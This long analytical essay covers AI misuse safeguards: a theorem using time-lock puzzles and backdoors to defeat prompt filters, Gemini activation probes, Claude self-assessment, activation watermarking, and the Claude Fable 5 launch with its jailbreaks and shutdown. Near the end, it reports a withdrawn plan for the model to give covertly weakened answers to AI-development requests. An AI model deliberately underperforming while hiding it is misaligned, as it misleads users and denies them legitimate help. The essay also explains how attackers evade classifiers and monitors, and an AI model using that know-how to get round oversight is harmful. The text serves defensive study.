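Ball and colleagues studied a filter that reads each prompt and either passes it to the model or rejects it. Its designers can test prompts on the model while they train the filter, but they can't look inside the model. The filter must pass nearly all innocent prompts, and there must be many different innocent prompts, as there are on any popular service. Under these conditions, the researchers showed that there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that any filter much faster than the model would flag the harmful prompts barely more often than innocent ones.

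The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is:

r^(2^t) mod n

The solver squares r and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and does this t times, each time starting from the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

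Take p = 11, q = 23, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. The solver has to start with 2 and square a million times modulo 253. The maker divides the exponent, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, by 10 × 22 = 220, gets a remainder of 56, and finds in a few steps that 2⁵⁶ mod 253 = 163. Anyone can factor 253, so real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The proof sets t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The difference between a harmful prompt and an innocent one depends on the puzzle's solution. The model finds the solution and behaves harmfully, but the filter can't distinguish the two prompts. The attacker needs little computing power, since making a puzzle is quick.

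It is less clear how much slower the model has to be than the filter. The formal theorem covers filters whose running times grow more slowly than t^ε, where t is the model's running time and ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion steps, t^ε is one million for ε = 0.5 and about 63 billion for ε = 0.9. A classifier that used 1% of the model's computation would take 10 billion steps, so the theorem would cover it if ε were 0.9 but not if ε were 0.5. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how running times grow and doesn't give exact limits for any particular size.

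Ball and colleagues also built the model in their proof to solve such puzzles. They show that no outside filter of this kind works for every model, which leaves open whether one works for Claude or GPT. They admit that their model is contrived, but point out that a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain also looked contrived until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but one example can't show how often flaws that look contrived get exploited.

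Other versions of the theorem cover filters that have more computing power than the model but still run in polynomial time. In these versions, the model must either share a secret key with the attacker or hold a private key that matches a public one, which amounts to a backdoor. A company that uses someone else's model has more reason to worry about such a backdoor than a provider that trained its own, although an attacker could in theory plant one in the provider's model through the attacks on training data that Barreno and colleagues classified.

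### Reading the answer instead

In the version with time-lock puzzles, the model's harmful answer is ordinary text, which an output classifier could still read and block. The theorem on filtering prompts alone therefore doesn't show that a system checking both prompts and outputs would fail.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters. For any model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But here the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle that neither the filter nor the model could feasibly solve. They picture nature as the judge, because some consequences appear only after someone acts on an answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

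This seems a reasonable model of advice whose effects are hard to foresee, but it is a poor model of instructions for making a nerve agent, because the user has to understand the instructions to use them. If a novice can follow them, a classifier trained on enough chemistry should be able to recognise them.

A provider could also rewrite prompts before passing them to the model, to try to remove whatever makes them dangerous. Ball and colleagues connect this to watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in a model's text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewriting, there is a model for which harmful prompts can survive it too.

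### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The theorems of Tramèr and of Glukhov and colleagues don't use cryptography. Those of Ball and colleagues do, and nobody has proved the assumptions behind them:

| Version of the theorem | Assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the secret primes | A fast way to factor large numbers |
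| Output filter | The same | The same |
| Model and attacker share a secret key | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | A fast way to reverse every such function |
| Model has a public key | Some form of public-key encryption is secure | A fast attack on every such system |

Factoring has become somewhat easier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, the second record in 16 days. Ordinary computers still could not factor the 2,048-bit numbers of RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Such records don't threaten the theorem, because the attacker can choose a longer number and the filter has to solve the puzzle in less time than the model takes to answer.

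More serious news came in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies didn't say which parts, but said that the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break RSA-2048. A practical method for factoring any large number would have broken it, so this report is evidence that the puzzles are still secure. But the labs are withholding their methods, and outsiders have less reason to trust the assumption than they had a year earlier.

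A large quantum computer would also break these puzzles. Cryptographers have built other puzzles that may resist quantum attack, using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ball and colleagues left extending their proof to lattice puzzles for future work. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judges the attack far from practical and notes that other findings strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. It also mentions that ordinary computers can attack structured lattices slightly faster as a result of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take. These findings don't rule out a lattice version of the proof.

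The version with a shared secret key looks safest, since it requires only one function that is hard to reverse. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had sped up the best attacks on a weakened form of the AES cipher by 200 to 800 times, but the full cipher was unaffected. A practical method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check would overturn all four versions. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI models were close to settling whether such a method exists, known as the P versus NP question, but it was still open in early December.

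Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the encryption that people use. Conversely, someone might break RSA-2048 with enormous computing power, and the theorem would still hold because longer numbers would still be safe. If a fast factoring method appeared, the proof would fail, but misuse classifiers wouldn't become any more reliable, because people were getting past them long before anyone suggested using time-lock puzzles to do it.

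### What real attackers and providers can do

The theorems establish whether a perfect filter can exist, but not how hard a particular filter is to beat. UK AISI compared two biology safeguards, and its experts took far longer to get past one than the other. Both results are consistent with every theorem here, but the difference could matter a great deal to a novice.

An attacker also needs a model that does what the proof requires. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models often made mistakes in the necessary calculations, but they expected models that could run code to do better. Models have presumably improved at these calculations since then, which makes the assumption about their abilities more realistic. But that improvement doesn't give ordinary models the specially built behaviour in Ball and colleagues' proof.

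The theorems also don't include any penalty for getting caught. Bans alone wouldn't help if harmful prompts were indistinguishable from innocent ones, because the provider would have no more reason to suspect the attacker than anyone else. But the provider could check a random 1% of prompts with as much computing time as the model itself uses. The resource argument wouldn't apply to those prompts, and an attacker who needed 100 harmful answers would have a 63% chance of being checked at least once.

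Human reviewers can't solve a time-lock puzzle either, but they can read the answers and ask a customer what the work is for. An identity check doesn't depend on recognising a harmful prompt.

Ball and colleagues' results also apply only to filters that can't see inside the model. Glukhov and colleagues left out methods that read a model's activations, though they doubted that such methods could give guarantees. But if the model has to work out what a disguised prompt means before it can answer, a monitor that reads its activations may be able to use the result without repeating the work.

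## Monitors built from the model they guard: Gemini's probes and Claude's self-assessment

A large model can often follow a request that a small filter doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues used a specially built model to prove that this gap can defeat a filter in principle. Filters already on the market had a much simpler version of the problem.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tested specialised filters that companies offer to protect chatbots. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between harmful, borderline and benign, and more than 5,000 versions of these rewritten as jailbreaks. For comparison, the researchers asked general models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, with no further instructions.

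The general models beat all the specialised filters. Two filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons and malware. Some filters flagged anything that looked like a known jailbreak, even if it only asked for a hot chocolate recipe. The best specialised filter, Nvidia's NeMo, was a general model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with an elaborate prompt.

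The comparison was a little unfair, because some of these filters were designed to spot jailbreaks and not harmful topics. The researchers also had no access to the private classifiers of companies like Anthropic. And their overall score was lenient about false alarms:

score = ¼ × (detection rate on jailbreaks) + ¼ × (detection rate on plain harmful requests) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5. If a filter's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, it would raise ten times as many false alarms, but its score would fall by less than 0.005. The general models clearly understood the prompts better, but the score can't show whether any of them was accurate enough to run on all traffic.

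Having a second model read every conversation could double a provider's computing costs if it were about as capable as the model it guards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tried to avoid this by reusing computation that the guarded model has already done.

### How a probe works

A probe reads the model's activations, which are lists of numbers, with one list for each token at each layer. Each list depends on the token and the text before it. The word "exploit" can therefore have different activations in a history of computer security and in a request to break into a server.

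*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a single layer near the middle of the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one learned weight for each number in an activation. If x is a token's activation, with d numbers, and w is the list of weights, the token's score is:

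w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

For a text of n tokens, the probe averages these scores, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p = σ(b + average of w · x over all n tokens), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a text with an average activation of (1.5, 0.5, 1), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. Adding b gives 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The provider acts if this score exceeds the threshold.

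This is much the same arithmetic as a spam filter that adds up word weights, but the probe's inputs already contain a good deal of what the large model has computed about the text. Training changes only w and b, not Gemini itself.

### A short request in a very long text

Averaging works badly on long texts. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 3.5, but in one of 1,000 tokens it is −0.91, which looks harmless.

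The probe could use the highest token score instead, but a long text has many more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to trigger the probe, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 tokens.

The Gemini researchers ran into both problems. Their long test prompts consisted mostly of computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set:

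| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe trained to use the highest scores (one version) | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens, with weights calculated from the activations, and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of one accidental high score while still letting a short harmful request stand out. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but was 22 times as expensive.

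Flash Lite, a smaller language model, missed more than half of the long attacks on its own, even though it read the whole text. A probe that used a larger model's activations did far better on this test.

### Disguised requests, and what a probe saves

The window probe did worse when the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each harmful request. An automated judge checked that the disguised requests still produced harmful answers. The probe missed 42% of these requests, while Flash, reading the text, missed 21%. In conversations that only gradually became harmful, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

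The researchers call the disguised requests "adaptive red teaming", but each was a single attempt with no feedback on whether it had worked. An earlier version that revised its attempts using feedback was not significantly better. Skilled people might do better, as they did in tests by Nasr and colleagues. The Gemini researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

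These results cast some doubt on the idea that a disguised request must be detectable in a model's activations. Flash identified more of the disguised requests when asked about them than the probe detected from Flash's activations. The model may have represented the necessary information in a form that a small probe at one layer couldn't use.

The miss rate also depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a miss. That weighting is sensible when attacks are rare, but it makes misses more likely. Another of their probes missed only 4% of the disguised requests but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

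A larger model wasn't always a better monitor either. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of the disguised requests, more than Flash did. But it also flagged fewer of the harmless questions about security, 7% compared with 14%, so it may simply have been more lenient.

The main advantage of probes is their low cost. The window probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, and its overall weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the other 8% to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. Because the margins of uncertainty overlap, the safer conclusion is that the combination was about as accurate as Flash and much cheaper.

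Google used these findings when it added probes to its customer-facing Gemini service. Anthropic had also studied putting a filter that needs little compute in front of a stronger model, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Its 2026 cascade screens all traffic with a probe.

### Asking Claude after it has answered

A probe reduces a model's activations to one score. Anthropic's other approach is to prompt the model for its own assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence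 reason.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory, in the KV cache. A separate classifier would have to process a 5,000-token conversation again in full, while self-assessment adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the additional computation at less than 2%. Customers don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

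A tight limit on answer length can disable a monitor that reasons before answering. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three such models to score prompts within a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the provider's software replaces an empty answer with a default score, nobody may notice that the monitor has stopped working. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, needed about two and a half times as many tokens for harmful prompts with an attack added as for simple harmless ones, so a limit that worked in ordinary testing could fail on attacks.

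Anthropic trained Claude to give its assessments directly. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the company's full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. During this stage Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the conversations before them, so that it wouldn't learn to write the harmful material it was judging. Anthropic then trained Claude further by rewarding it for matching the stronger model's assessments on points such as the type of harm and the priority.

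The same report describes a test of four model sizes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. This is better evidence for the bitter lesson than the French benchmark, because the models used the same method and differed mainly in size. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of one category, either cyberattacks or financial fraud, from the training data, and detection of that category hardly fell. A classifier that had only memorised the kinds of misuse it was trained on would have done much worse.

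### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier considered high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier was another language model with a detailed prompt, so these figures measure agreement between two models. They are not strict detection rates, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations both models missed.

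Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 800, or 624. Its true detection rate is 62% if it misses all of the other 200 and 82% if it catches them all, but in the second case the test would count those 200 correct flags as false positives.

If the classifier used as the standard in this test was the same model used to train Claude, or a similar one, part of the 78% comes from Claude having learned to make the same mistakes.

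Some evidence doesn't depend on this comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 says that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These cases show that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other methods, but not how much misuse it misses.

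Self-assessment has a false-positive rate of 1%, so nearly all of its flags would be wrong when misuse is rare. This makes it unsuitable for automatic bans, but its priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious flags. Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team.

Self-assessment would also be a poor way to block answers. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, blocking based on it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can tell from a block, but not from a silent flag, when to reword a request.

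### When the monitor shares the model's mistakes

That test lends some support to an objection by Andrew O'Shei, a software developer and teacher. His *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026) points out that if a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to cooperate, self-assessment relies on the same weights to detect it. A small separate filter understands less, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. The 54% of attacks that still succeeded are about two-thirds of the original 79%, so an attack that got past Claude's refusals usually got past its self-assessment too. Some of those attackers may have succeeded only because the blocks helped them adjust.

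However, models are often better at recognising a harmful request than at refusing it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared how models responded to a prompt with how they classified it when asked. The two were inconsistent on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. These figures include harmless requests that a model refused, but in many cases the model answered a request that it had classified as harmful. Asking a model to classify a request can therefore catch misuse that its first response allowed. However, the models classified the prompts separately, which is easier than judging a conversation in which they have already cooperated.

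Sharing the model's computation can also help a monitor detect harm. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared two text-reading filters with a probe on several kinds of jailbreak. On jailbreaks from an automated search, one text filter had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and the other had 0.79. The probe had 0.87, so the model's activations contained signs of harm that the text filters missed. But at a 1% false-positive rate, even the probe missed 75% of the harmful answers.

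A separate monitor isn't fully independent either, since it probably learned from similar data. Leong used an automated search to create 49 harmful inputs that one safety classifier scored as safe. Comparing its scores with a second classifier's, Llama Guard, exposed 37 of them, and the best alternative exposed 46. But an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe. A second classifier seems to protect well against attackers who don't know it is there, and much less well against those who do.

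Even a fully independent computation would inherit errors from its training. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognise a new type of fraud, Claude is less likely to learn to flag it, so a provider that uses self-assessment still needs people to read a random sample of conversations.

### A monitor with a secret key

If a provider uses an open-weight model with a published filter, attackers can practise on their own copies of both, and the provider never sees the failed attempts. Keeping the probe's weights secret doesn't help much, because anyone with the model can train a similar probe.

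Cryptographers' standard answer to this is Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and make its security depend on a secret key. Aremu and colleagues applied the principle to a monitor, in a method called activation watermarking. An ordinary probe relies on a direction in the model's activations that already corresponds to harm. Activation watermarking instead uses a secret key to pick a random direction w, then trains the model to move its activations towards w whenever it writes something harmful.

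To check an answer, the monitor measures how closely each token's activation h points in the secret direction:

c = (h · w) / (|h| × |w|)

This value, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor averages c over the answer, giving later tokens more weight because harm tends to become more explicit, and raises an alert if the average exceeds a threshold. During training, each token adds one of these amounts to the total that the training tries to minimise:

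harmful answer: (change in the model's predictions) − λ × c

harmless answer: (change in the model's predictions) + λ × c

The first part keeps the model's answers close to its original ones. The second pushes harmful activations towards w and harmless ones away from it, with a strength set by λ. Training also gives later tokens more weight.

An attacker without the key can build an imitation with a different random direction, but practising on it should help little. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so they are almost at right angles.

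Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model. They used an automated attack in two versions, one that ignored the monitor and one that practised on an imitation of it. These are the shares of harmful answers that went undetected at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Attack that ignored the monitor | Attack that practised on an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, reading text | 90% | 85% |
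| Qwen3Guard, reading text | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Practice made the attack more effective against the ordinary probe, as expected, but less effective against the watermark. The attack evaded the watermark less than half as often as it evaded any other monitor.

But attackers can choose not to practise. The simpler attack works better against the watermark, going undetected 68% of the time. If attackers use whichever version works better against each monitor, evasion is 68% with the watermark and 88% with the best of the other three monitors. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the comparison of practised attacks suggests.

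An attacker could also practise on several keys at once. Aremu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate attacks and kept the 16 that evaded four keys. Six of these also evaded a fifth, about the same rate as after practising on one key. The extra practice didn't seem to help, but 16 attacks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

All of these tests assume that attackers never learn whether the monitor has flagged them, so the method, like self-assessment, suits silent review better than blocking. It also makes the model slightly worse, lowering its scores by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test and 1.7 on a mathematics test. If the key leaked, the provider would have to train the model again with a new one.

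A key also doesn't make a monitor better at recognizing harm. The watermark is trained to recognize harm using other models' labels, so it may miss whatever they miss. Anthropic and Google already keep their models' weights secret, which makes it harder for attackers to build a good imitation. The method would be most useful to a company that hosts an open-weight model, because its attackers can download nearly everything else they need to practise.

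## Claude Fable 5: blocked users, a jailbreak and an export control

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at hacking. Two months later Anthropic offered a model of the same class to everyone, saying its safeguards were now good enough.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to the same group of defenders, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the customer saw a notice. Developers who called the model from their own software got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

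The cybersecurity safeguard was a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues had built for weapons requests. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic started the safeguard's training data with a collection of forbidden exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then attacks generated by its automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it expected widespread abuse to take that form.

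Anthropic said that at least one classifier fired in under 5% of sessions on average. Misuse is rare, so nearly all of these sessions were probably innocent. Biologists saw far more fallbacks than most customers did, because Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry to another model. Anthropic said it had accepted these false positives to release the model sooner.

### What the testers managed before launch

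ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Without safeguards, the model gained full control in more than half of them. When the classifiers were on, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The attempts included no effort to avoid detection.

An automated attacker did make that effort, with up to 400 turns for each short hacking task and the ability to go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a serious weakness because some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

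The launch announcement also mentions a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that work was on Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards, rather than on Fable 5. Participants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Neither group could automate its attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

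Two other results differ because of how the testers worked. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. Within a few hours, UK AISI's red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful requests. AISI's testers had adapted their jailbreak to Fable 5's defences, while the public ones dated from older defences. Carlini and colleagues had warned about this difference in the case of image classifiers.

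With about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole long task. AISI was still testing the model when Anthropic released it. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt one of its jailbreaks to the final safeguards, and that jailbreak worked on a single difficult task.

Anthropic had expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by leading experts, and it wrote at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could look for attacks the classifiers had missed.

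### How a safety margin works

Anthropic chose to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. This margin also protects against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that unblocks only these requests does little damage.

Suppose dangerous requests all score 0.8 or more and harmless ones score less. If nobody tried to fool the classifier, a threshold of 0.8 would block all the dangerous requests and nothing else. But a jailbreak that lowered every score by 0.2 would let through any dangerous request that would otherwise have scored below 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the same jailbreak would only let through extra requests that would otherwise have scored between 0.5 and 0.7, all of which are harmless. However, the lower threshold would also block honest customers' requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8.

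Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it only reaches into the margin or a little beyond it. It places narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, between minor and universal ones. The margin helps most against jailbreaks that lower scores slightly. It wouldn't help against one that made a request for ransomware look like a request for a cake recipe, because the score would fall from near 1 to near 0, past any margin. The margin also depends on the classifier ranking requests correctly by danger.

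In July Anthropic published the four categories of use that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding software flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
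| Benign | Debugging a program | Allow |

Even the first category includes legitimate work. Security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. In the second category, the difference between a professional and a criminal is whether the network's owner has given permission. The request may not show that, so Anthropic blocks both. It recommends that security professionals apply for verified access to Opus 4.8.

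Anthropic divides the search for software flaws into two categories. It wants to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models could find, because defenders need to find them, and to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. But the same request can lead to either kind. A classifier can't determine from "check this file for security problems" how well hidden the problems are, and this may become clear only after Fable 5 has found them. The boundary between the categories also changes each time another company releases a stronger model.

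### Complaints about false positives

The classifiers also affected programmers whose work had nothing to do with hacking. it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers who were switched to Opus after asking for a search for unused lines of code. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, as did those whose files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that marks code where the programmer is responsible for some checks the compiler normally does, and a hook is a common way to attach one piece of code to another.

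These are individual reports, so they can't show how often such mistakes happened. They also seem to conflict with a finding by 10a Labs, one of the firms that tested the safeguards before launch, that the classifiers recognised the overall pattern of an attack and not just risky words. Both could be true if a classifier recognises the pattern when the input contains a whole attack, but relies on single words when there is little other context.

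Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him, along with researchers who were angrier and had a different complaint.

### A safeguard that customers couldn't see

The first version of the system card described one more safeguard, for requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it. If a customer wanted help with, for example, training infrastructure or chip design for such a model, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the customer, rather than refuse or fall back. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations, or applying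 a small set of retrained weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

The policy drew strong criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it helped people who argue that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow.

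Anthropic apologised and changed course within two days of the launch. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and produce very few false positives.

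This is because a customer who sees every fallback can send many versions of a request and keep whichever ones get through. Suppose an attacker can lower a request's score by 0.3 with this feedback but only 0.1 without it. The visible safeguard then needs a safety margin three times as wide as a hidden one, and honest customers' requests that score in the extra band also trigger the fallback. Anthropic gave no measurements, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

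The same reasoning favours silent flags over visible blocks in Anthropic's self-assessment system. But a silent flag doesn't change the customer's answer, whereas a silently weakened answer misleads anyone who triggers it by mistake, who then has no reason to complain, reword the question or try another model. Outsiders can't count such mistakes either, so customers would have had to take the claim of "very few" on trust. The secrecy might not have lasted anyway, because the intended targets were rival AI developers, who are better equipped than almost anyone to put the same question to several models and notice that one answer is oddly poor.

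### From a report by Amazon to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had meanwhile found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

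A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It imposed export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic now needed government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

The order didn't mention American customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. A provider that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, though it would still have had to lock out its own foreign employees.

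### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. By his account, which Fortune (2026) also reported, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. IAPP repeats another official's remark to Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging.

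An official also told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Amazon's researchers had found only modest flaws. Without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The classifiers did much to keep the public from using that ability. Somebody had got past them within two days of launch, and on the Friday afternoon nobody could say how much more of the ability the same method might expose.

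The order may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports worries that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order included Mythos 5, since a jailbreak for Fable 5 gave nothing new to Mythos 5 users, who already had the model without cybersecurity safeguards.

### The case against the order

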